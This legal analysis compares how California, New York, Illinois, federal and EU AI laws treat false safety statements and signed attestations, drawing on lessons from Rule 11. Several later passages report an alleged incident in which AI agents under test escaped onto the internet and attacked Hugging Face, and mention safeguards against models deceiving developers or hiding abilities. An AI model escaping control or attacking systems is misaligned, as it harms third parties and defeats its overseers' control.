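The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois forbid developers to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but none requires a company executive to sign a statement about safety. Illinois also requires an annual audit that an outside auditor must sign. California's privacy rules, which cover many businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, do require executives to sign.

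### SB 1047 and the officer's signature

California came closest to imposing a personal duty on frontier developers in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The June 5 draft required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign an annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury. The certification had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm.

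The draft required two other certifications under penalty of perjury but did not specify who had to sign them. A developer could exempt a model from most of the duties before training it, if it expected the model to be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify the basis for that judgment. Otherwise, the developer had to test the model after training and certify the results.

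An officer who sincerely signed a careless certificate would not have committed perjury, but the exemption itself had an objective standard. A developer's claim to it was unreasonable if the developer overlooked a foreseeable risk, including one that a developer of a comparable model had already identified. A developer that made a good-faith error could correct it by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it complied. Rule 11's safe harbor starts when an opponent points out the problem, but here the developer had to find the mistake itself.

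The text that the California Legislature passed in late August kept the officer's signature but dropped the reference to perjury. The same officers had to sign an annual "statement of compliance" for the state's attorney general, with the first due within 30 days of the model's release. This version also required more of the signer in one respect, because the statement had to explain how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed and the outsiders relied on. Unlike a Rule 11 signature, the statement would have given an investigator a specific account to check.

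The final text also weakened the civil penalties. Under the June draft, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for a later one, whether or not anyone was hurt. The final version kept the percentages but applied them only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million. A false statement of compliance that harmed nobody would have carried no such fine, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to stop the violation. Because the fines applied to the developer and the perjury penalty had been removed, the officer who signed would have faced little personal legal risk under the bill.

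The final text also required an annual outside audit from 2026. The lead auditor would have signed to certify the results, so both an insider and an outsider would have signed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then convened the experts whose June 2025 report shaped its successor.

### How the good-faith exception entered SB 53

That successor, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and large ones must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. No officer or auditor has to sign any of these documents.

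The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* instead bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

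SB 1047 had also covered false statements about a developer's safety protocol, but only where they already violated another state law. SB 53 banned such statements whether or not they violated another law. *CalCompute* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes an early version of this ban with no exception for honest mistakes. The committee wanted to add annual audits starting in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

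At a second hearing on September 11, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had since been "substantially amended" on the Assembly floor (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). *Artificial intelligence models* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), the committee's new analysis, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The ban no longer applied to statements a developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The amendments also removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

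The analysis does not identify who asked for the exception. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and three trade associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. Not all of the changes favored developers. By September the bill also included the second ban, on false statements about following the framework, which was not in the version described in July.

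### What the exception excuses

The ban itself doesn't mention what the developer knew or intended. The exception excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith, which is a subjective standard, and the statement was reasonable, which is an objective one. A developer who was sincere but careless is therefore not excused.

Suppose a developer reports that it tested a newly released model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Its staff had tested an earlier version, and the report's writer never asked which version they tested. The writer believed the statement, but one question to the testing team would have exposed the error, so a court could well find the statement unreasonable. If the writer had asked and an employee had produced a convincing but falsified test record, the company would have a much better defense. The exception therefore resembles the 1983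 version of Rule 11 more than the 1938 version.

Rule 11 identifies the person whose inquiry counts, but the good-faith exception does not specify whose good faith represents the company's. Dozens of employees may contribute to a transparency report, and the one who writes a sentence may believe it while another knows it is false. The exception also does not specify whether the developer must prove that it acted reasonably or the attorney general must prove that it did not.

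The exception depends on whether a statement was reasonable when the developer made it, and the ban does not expressly require the developer to correct such a statement after discovering an error. Rule 11, by contrast, has imposed a continuing duty since 1993. SB 53 also has no safe harbor, so a developer that carelessly publishes a false statement and fixes it the next day has still broken the law, though the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

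SB 53 bans every frontier developer from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but a California Legislature analysis of the bill lists civil penalties only for large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would face no fine under SB 53 for breaking the ban, though more general laws against deceptive business practices might still apply.

### New York dropped "knowingly"

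New York began with a different rule but ended with almost the same wording. The version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), forbade large developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. It had no good-faith exception, but there was little need for one because the ban covered only knowing violations. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

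According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, signed that version on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment with the changes on March 27, 2026. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's two bans and its exception, and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

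The exception narrowed California's ban, which had covered every materially false statement, but New York added it while broadening its own ban. The developer that reported a test on the wrong version would not have violated New York's original text, because the writer didn't know the statement was false, but it could be liable under the amended text. The amendment also removed the explicit reference to omissions and cut the maximum penalty per violation to a tenth of what it had been.

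Under the RAISE Act, only the attorney general can sue over a false statement. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. The act does not require an annual certificate like the one the department requires for cybersecurity, but the office may write rules and can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may have some room to add one.

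Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, giving administrative details, including the company's addresses and major owners, and listing people the office can contact. The primary contact must answer inquiries but does not vouch for the company's safety. A developer that submits false information can be fined up to $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it. A daily fine encourages prompt correction, but New York applies it only to this statement and not to claims about catastrophic risk.

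### Illinois gave the signature to an auditor

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the third state to adopt such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. They say the law goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which match New York's.

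The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state senate, contains the same bans and good-faith exception as California's law. It also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result of the audit. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

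The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for frameworks and transparency, describe any significant departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The audited requirements include the ban on false statements, so the auditor should in principle check whether the developer's public claims about risk were true.

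However, this check comes after publication. A developer could release a model with a false report in February, and the auditor might not examine it until the following winter. The auditor also certifies only the audit results, so nobody has to vouch for the developer's original statement when the public first relies on it. The bill's civil penalties apply to large developers but not to auditors, who would answer for a false report only under other laws or their contracts.

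### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. If enacted, it would create national rules similar to those in the three states and bar states from imposing their own on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of that ban. The bill would preserve state laws on how deployers use AI.

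The bill as introduced forbids a frontier developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, in a transparency report. It has the same exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would rarely apply, because a developer can rarely make a statement in good faith while knowing that it is inaccurate, but it might protect a deliberate simplification, such as a rounded test score. The developer that never asked which version its staff had tested would not violate this ban. The ban also covers only transparency reports, while the states' bans cover statements made anywhere.

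The bill is stricter about less important information. A large developer that submits false information in its registration, such as a wrong list of owners, faces a penalty of $10,000 a day even if it didn't know of the error. The same is true of material misrepresentations in another document, which the largest developers must submit after an outside assessment. But a careless mistake about catastrophic risk in a transparency report would not break the ban.

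The bill requires signatures from two kinds of outside reviewer. Large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they followed their frameworks, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". It judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which a compliance audit does not assess.

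The verification organization must report at least every six months. Its responsible official signs a certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the official then has a week to sign an opinion on whether those plans are adequate. If the organization later finds that something the developer told the government after an assessment is no longer accurate, it must report this within seven days. The state laws give the government no such way to learn of errors, although this duty falls on the verification organization rather than the developer.

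The official who signs would face little personal risk under the bill. A verification organization may not knowingly misrepresent anything material and can lose its license for breaking the rules. But the civil penalties in that part of the bill apply only to developers. The organization would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

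No officer of the developer has to sign the framework, the transparency report or the registration. The sponsors' summary, which covers all nine sections, mentions no such signature either. An executive who knowingly lied to the Commerce Department could still be prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements to the government, which doesn't require a signature.

The bill's fines could be far larger than the states'. Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that knowingly left a false transparency report uncorrected for 30 days could face up to $30 million in fines if a court treated the violation as continuing. The bill has no safe harbor, but each day of delay in correcting the report could add to the fine.

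### Deployers: executives, assessments and declarations

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, require a personal attestation. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risks of certain uses of personal information, including using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. A member of the executive team who is directly responsible for the assessments must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried them out and that the information submitted about the assessments is true. The first submissions, covering 2026 and 2027, are due by April 1, 2028.

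The executive attests that an assessment took place, not that the system is fair or safe. This is much easier to verify than the certification in the June draft of SB 1047, which required an officer to certify that the company had met open-ended duties to prevent unreasonable risks. The business submits only a summary, but it must produce the full assessment within 30 days if the state's privacy agency or attorney general demands it. An investigator can therefore easily find out if an executive has attested to an assessment that never happened.

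Colorado's 2024 AI law imposed duties only on companies and did not require any executive to sign an attestation. Companies that deployed AI in areas such as employment, housing and lending had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, complete impact assessments and publish a statement about the systems they used. A deployer had a defense if it found a violation through its own testing or review, corrected it, and followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to revise it, so the 2024 text illustrates one possible design but is not a safe guide to what Colorado deployers must do now.

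The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of each high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to sign a declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer doesn't have to sign. The declaration must give the signer's name and role. It must also state that the provider alone is responsible for the declaration, so the signer speaks for the company without taking on its liability. A provider that learns its system doesn't comply must fix, withdraw or disable it.

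These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The EU's 2026 revision moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set a date of August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

### Who is bound?

Of these measures, only the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 and California's privacy rules put the signer at risk of prosecution for the attestation itself. Under the final SB 1047 and the EU's declaration, a named person signs but the company bears the penalties. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Colorado's 2024 law bind the company without requiring anyone to sign.

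Over about two years, legislation on frontier developers stopped relying on signatures from the companies' own officers. In June 2024, SB 1047 relied on an officer's signature, and by August it required signatures from both an officer and an auditor. SB 53 and the RAISE Act then required neither. In 2026, Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act required signatures again, but only from outsiders.

| Measure | Who speaks, and about what | Does a named person sign? | Standard of fault | Is correction allowed? | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
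|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Developer, on compliance and hazardous capabilities | Yes, chief technology officer or above | Knowing falsehood for perjury | Yes, for good-faith errors about exemptions | Attorney general; prosecutors for perjury | 10% of computing cost, then 30%; prosecution for perjury |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Developer, on compliance and how the officer verified it | Yes, the same officers, plus the lead auditor | None stated for the officer's statement | No provision | Attorney general | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only for harm or imminent danger |
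| SB 53 (California) | Developer, on catastrophic risk and its framework | No | Any materially false or misleading statement, unless reasonable and in good faith | No safe harbor | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same as SB 53 | No | Same as SB 53 | No safe harbor; daily fine until registration errors are corrected | Attorney general; state office for registration | $1 million, then $3 million |
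| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53, plus an auditor on compliance | Yes, the lead auditor | Same as SB 53 | Same as New York | Attorney general; state agency for registration | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer, on each model; auditor and verification organization, on its safeguards | Yes, but only outsiders | Knowing inaccuracy in transparency reports | No safe harbor; daily penalties | U.S. attorney general and participating states | $1 million per violation per day for false reports |
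| California privacy rules | Business, on whether it assessed risks | Yes, a responsible executive | Knowing falsehood for perjury; none needed for ordinary fines | At the agency's discretion | Privacy agency or attorney general; prosecutors for perjury | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional; prosecution for perjury |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 text | Deployer, on the systems it uses and their effects | No | Reasonable care | Yes, as a defense | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
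| EU AI Act | Provider, on whether a high-risk system conforms | Yes, on the provider's behalf | No intent needed, though it affects the fine | Yes, and the provider must act | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

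## Which findings about lawyers carry over to AI companies?

The findings about Rule 11 carry over best to statements about what an AI company did, such as which tests it ran, and worst to statements about what its models cannot do. Courts could enforce Rule 11 with little extra work because an opponent read every filing and a judge had to study the case anyway. AI companies' statements get neither kind of scrutiny, so an attestation duty would probably deter less carelessness and cause fewer side disputes than Rule 11 did. The chilling effect would also differ, because a company that fears a penalty can keep selling its product and say less about it.

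| Condition under Rule 11 | Does AI attestation have it? | Deterrence | Side disputes | Chilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent reads every filing and gains from exposing errors | No; watchdog groups, whistleblowers and attorneys general are partial substitutes | Weaker, since many errors go unnoticed | Far fewer | Less fear of tactical accusations |
| A judge studies the merits anyway | No; auditors will do some of this in Illinois from 2028 | Weaker until something goes wrong | Each takes much longer | More fear of hindsight |
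| Settled sources show whether a statement is true | Yes for the company's actions, often no for the model's abilities | Better for statements about actions | Arguments over wording and expert judgment | Vaguer statements about risk |
| Many signers have small stakes | No; a few very large companies | Modest fines matter little | Well-funded, sometimes over the law itself | Little lost business, but less candor |
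| Signers can lose a professional license | No; executives can lose jobs and reputations | Weaker | Less reason to fight over a reprimand | Less fear of losing a livelihood |

### Nobody has to read the attestation

Under the 1983 version of Rule 11, opponents started nearly all sanctions disputes. They had to read each filing anyway, and they could recover legal fees if they exposed a violation.

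A developer's safety report may have many readers, but none of them has the job of finding its errors. Researchers and watchdog groups can compare the report with the company's other public statements, but they can't demand the test records. Rival developers have the expertise and might gain from exposing an error, but they publish similar reports and could expect similar accusations in return.

An AI company's employees are the most likely to know when one of its statements is false. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Opposing lawyers are paid to point out false statements, but even a protected employee risks their career by doing so.

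State attorneys general are the strongest substitute because they can demand documents, but they usually need a reason to investigate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

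Even then, the state struggled to get information. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But it also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a fact that an outside researcher could hardly have discovered.

If most errors go unnoticed, a fine has to be very large to make checking worthwhile. Suppose verifying a report costs a developer $100,000 and the maximum fine is $1 million, as in California. Under the earlier test, checking is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of that fine by at least ten percentage points. The SEC's record with false executive certificates suggests that the developer's total risk of being fined would be much lower than 10%.

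### No judge is already studying the case

A judge who ruled on Rule 11 sanctions usually had to decide the underlying claim anyway, so the sanctions ruling took little extra work. A prosecutor or judge who suspects that an AI company's safety report was careless must first learn how the company tests its models. Enforcement will therefore probably consist of a few long investigations instead of many short disputes.

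Auditors can supply some of the missing scrutiny. From 2028, Illinois will require an auditor to examine each large developer's records every year, even if nobody complains. Rule 11 never had judges regularly review lawyers' preparation. But the audit replaces only part of what an opponent does, because an auditor has no reason to hope for a violation and may want to stay on good terms with the client.

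An annual audit could also reduce the hindsight bias that was a problem under the 1983 rule. Courts will tend to examine AI companies' statements after an accident, when a danger the company underestimated looks obvious. An auditor who reviews the same statement before anything has gone wrong can judge it more fairly.

### Few signers and large stakes

Many of the people who sign papers under Rule 11 are solo lawyers, for whom a $3,000 sanction hurts. SB 53's fullest duties, by contrast, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest of these developers.

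When few people sign, courts also have few chances to explain what the duty requires. Judges in the same district still disagreed about Rule 11 at the end of the 1980s, after hundreds of rulings. Frontier developers may wait years for even a few decisions.

Large companies can afford to challenge the duty itself. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has sued to block a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. Sokhansanj writes that xAI calls the requirement compelled speech and a forced disclosure of trade secrets, and that these arguments could also apply to other transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries and have not sued. Side disputes over AI attestations may therefore concern whether the government can demand a statement at all, a question that rarely arises when a lawyer chooses to file a lawsuit.

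Developers' wealth should also protect them from the chilling effect that critics feared Rule 11 would have on civil rights plaintiffs, as wealth seems to have protected the environmental groups that Tobias studied. A developer is unlikely to abandon a profitable model over a $1 million fine.

An attestation rule may make an AI developer less candid. A plaintiff may lose the case by leaving facts out of a complaint, but a developer may face no consequence for leaving a promise out of its framework. SB 53 makes developers follow their frameworks but lets them decide much of the content, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

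Lawyers can also lose their license to practice, and the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* reported three lawyers to the state bar. AI executives don't need a license. They can lose their jobs, but that depends on a board that may have benefited from the misleading statement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outside organization that reviews a developer's safeguards could lose its government license, but the developer's executives still wouldn't need one.

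### Why an honest signer can be wrong

Lawyers can look up a decision to see whether it exists, but a developer has no comparable way to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model breaks into a system during a test, it can do so under at least those conditions. But if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

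Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of 200. Testers who make 300 independent attempts have a 22% chance of seeing no success. They could honestly report that the model failed every time, although a hacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 50 times. With 600 attempts, the testers' chance of seeing no success falls to 5%, but they still learn nothing about tasks or tools they didn't try.

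OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released in February 2026, describes the limits of its three cybersecurity tests. The first, a set of hacking puzzles, measures isolated skills rather than whole campaigns. The second covers only web applications, and OpenAI could run just 34 of its 40 challenges because of technical problems. The third uses a simulated network with no active defenders and fewer distractions than a real one, so a model may do better there than in an actual attack.

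A good score therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous in the real world either. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of risk, though it had no definitive evidence for it.

Small differences between models can also be hard to interpret. On the web application test, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times. If both models had 102 attempts, the gap is about three successes, which could easily be due to chance. Yet OpenAI had judged the earlier model too inconsistent for the High category.

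Developers can correct for some known problems with their tests. A model that refuses to answer questions about biological weapons may look as if it doesn't know the answers. On one biology test, an earlier OpenAI model refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which lowered its score. OpenAI counts such responses as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A court could reasonably expect precautions like this, much as it expects a lawyer to read a decision before citing it.

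If courts punish honest errors as often as careless ones, the threat of punishment gives developers no reason to check. Suppose a developer who tests carelessly has a 10% chance of a $1 million fine. If judges can recognize careful work and fine careful developers only 1% of the time, testing properly saves $90,000 in expected fines. If they judge mainly by the result and fine careful developers 8% of the time, it saves $20,000.

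An objective standard like Rule 11's reduces this problem because judges examine the inquiry rather than the outcome. But judges then need to know how much testing is enough, and experts are still working this out. OpenAI, for example, has revised its cybersecurity tests several times since April 2025. Developers may respond by writing that they "cannot rule out" a danger. This is almost always true, but the public learns little from it unless developers also explain what they tested and how the model did.

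### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to an early public accusation under SB 53. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to safeguards for risky models. Nolan (2026) reports both sides' arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had put the model in the High category but apparently released it without these safeguards. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed.

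OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in indirect tests, and that internal experts had agreed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such autonomy.

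The Midas Project replied that one of OpenAI's less advanced models had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the rule was unclear.

OpenAI's own report partly supports its critics. OpenAI wrote that the model could take on "long-running tasks" and make sustained progress over long periods, though completing a long coding task may fall short of what the framework means by autonomy. OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It assumed that the model might have high cybersecurity skills, but relied on indirect tests to conclude that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI could defend this difference because the model had passed the cybersecurity thresholds but, by its account, had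 not shown long-range autonomy.

**A knowing standard** would probably protect OpenAI, because the state would have to prove that the company knew its framework required the safeguards when it said it had complied. OpenAI published its interpretation with the model and could cite its own experts' judgment. To win, the state would probably need internal messages showing that staff privately read the rule as the Midas Project did.

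**An objective standard** would make the case much closer. A court would ask whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable and whether its tests were good enough to support its conclusion about autonomy. The admitted ambiguity helps OpenAI, but less than it would help a lawyer who had misread a confusing court decision, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time. Judges in Kassin's experiment disagreed about identical filings, so the result might depend on the judge.

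SB 53 applies something close to this standard to OpenAI's statements about compliance. But the law also requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and its good-faith exception covers only statements. If the Midas Project was right about what the framework required, an honest misreading of it might excuse OpenAI's statements but not the release.

**A safe harbor** would work less well here than in court, where withdrawing a groundless claim means the opponent no longer has to answer it. Suppose the Midas Project could send OpenAI a formal notice that gave it 21 days to correct the problem. OpenAI might add the safeguards, which would protect the public sooner than a lawsuit could. But it might instead just insert the words "in conjunction with" into its framework, and the model would remain in use without the safeguards.

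The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that the July attack on Hugging Face had raised new questions about OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard. But the attack involved experimental models, so it does not prove that OpenAI misread its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### California sues over false assurances

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers the community, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, so the state can use it to raise violations of other laws.

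Many of the allegations nevertheless concern false statements about safety, though California has yet to prove any of them. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. The state wants civil penalties and a court order to change the company's practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). It also blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

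The older Unfair Competition Law may be easier to use than SB 53 because the state generally needs to show that the public was likely to be deceived, not that the company knew its statement was false. The older law also has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not automatically a defense.

SB 53 had already proved too narrow to require a report of the attack, which state officials said did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thought the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

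A group of 15 states also demanded answers about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a letter dated August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. This is close to an accusation that OpenAI had made no reasonable inquiry. The experience with Rule 11 applies best here, because OpenAI could have checked whether the environment was isolated far more easily than whether a model lacked an ability.

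California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before suing, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports. The state still bases its allegations on "information and belief", the phrase plaintiffs use for facts they cannot yet prove firsthand. Discovery may now give it access to more of OpenAI's records. The state is in a similar position to the plaintiffs in the 1980s who had to sue before they could see the evidence.

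Authorities also followed a similar sequence when they enforced executive certificates in finance and cybersecurity. They acted after visible harm and used a broad law against deception. This suggests that bans on false statements will mainly deter errors that could lead to a public disaster, and will do little about careless claims that never cause one.

### Should executives be personally liable?

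The strongest reason to make executives sign is that company fines are small compared with the revenue from a successful model. An executive who could personally lose $100,000, or go to prison, has more reason to ask whether the tests took place. Senior executives can also order more tests or delay a release, which few of the engineers running the tests can do.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues more broadly that AI companies today resemble public companies before the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, because they know far more than outsiders, profit from favorable reports and face no independent check. It proposes personal certification together with independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. A law that copied only the certification requirement might not achieve the same results as Sarbanes-Oxley.

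One objection is that personal liability produces defensive paperwork, like the chains of sub-certification that followed Sarbanes-Oxley. At an AI company, the people who could best improve the tests might spend their time signing statements about them. Employees might also stop writing down their doubts, because an email about a problem could later be used to prove that an executive knew of it. This danger is greatest when liability requires knowledge, because executives then benefit from staying uninformed. An objective standard reduces that benefit but gives them more reason to demand records.

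Personal liability could also lead to vaguer commitments. OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex already depends partly on an ambiguous sentence in its framework. An executive who could go to prison for a false certificate would have even more reason to prefer phrases such as "appropriate safeguards", which are hard to prove false. Investigators may still find the records behind a vague promise useful, but the public would learn less from the document.

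A third risk is that a company, if the law lets it pick the signer, will choose a scapegoat with an impressive title but no power to stop a release. The SEC's actions over false certificates have mostly involved officers of small companies, so the threat of punishment may not reach the most powerful executives. A certificate also did not enable prosecutors to convict HealthSouth's chief executive, though many of his subordinates pleaded guilty.

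These objections are strongest when executives must certify a judgment that experts dispute, such as that a model is safe, and weaker when they certify a fact they can confirm, such as that testers used the version the company released. A vague answer about such a fact is easy to notice, and a junior employee who gives a false answer leaves records that contradict it.

Prosecutors can pursue executives without a certificate. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's consumer protection law and common law, neither of which requires a signed attestation. But without a signature, the state must connect Altman to the conduct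 in some other way. A signed certificate would help establish who made a statement, though not whether that person knew it was false.

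## How should an AI attestation duty be written?

An AI attestation duty should cover facts that a signer can check, such as which tests a company ran and their results. The evidence from Rule 11 also supports discretionary penalties paid to the public, and some protection for signers who correct mistakes. It is less useful for deciding who should sign, or what to do when a false statement has already helped a dangerous model reach the public.

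| Choice | Suggested rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What to attest | Tests, versions, results and gaps, not safety | Some evidence, from executive and cybersecurity certificates |
| Standard of fault | Reasonable inquiry for the company, knowledge for the officer | Some evidence for the company, judgment for the officer |
| Uncertainty | Allowed if the signer explains the gap | Judgment |
| Correction period | Only for errors the company reports first | Evidence for a correction period, judgment on its limits |
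| Who starts proceedings | A regulator, which must answer complaints | Evidence against the extremes, judgment on the middle course |
| Penalties | Optional, and paid to the public | Evidence |
| Audits | In addition to the developer's signature | Judgment |
| Deployers | May rely on facts only the developer can check | Judgment |

### What should the signer vouch for?

The public most wants to know whether a model is safe. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from a US agency that advises the president on technology, quotes three advocacy groups that wanted companies to prove their AI products "are not harmful". But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that designing tests that measure what assessors want to know is "notoriously difficult". An honest officer asked to attest that a model is safe would have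 to refuse or add so many qualifications that the statement meant little. NTIA also reports a concern that requiring certification before release would favor large, established companies.

Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers certify each year that they have followed their own safety frameworks. Such a certification is easier to check, but a developer can make compliance easy by promising little. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes federal minimum standards that would limit this problem. Regulators would update the standards periodically but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

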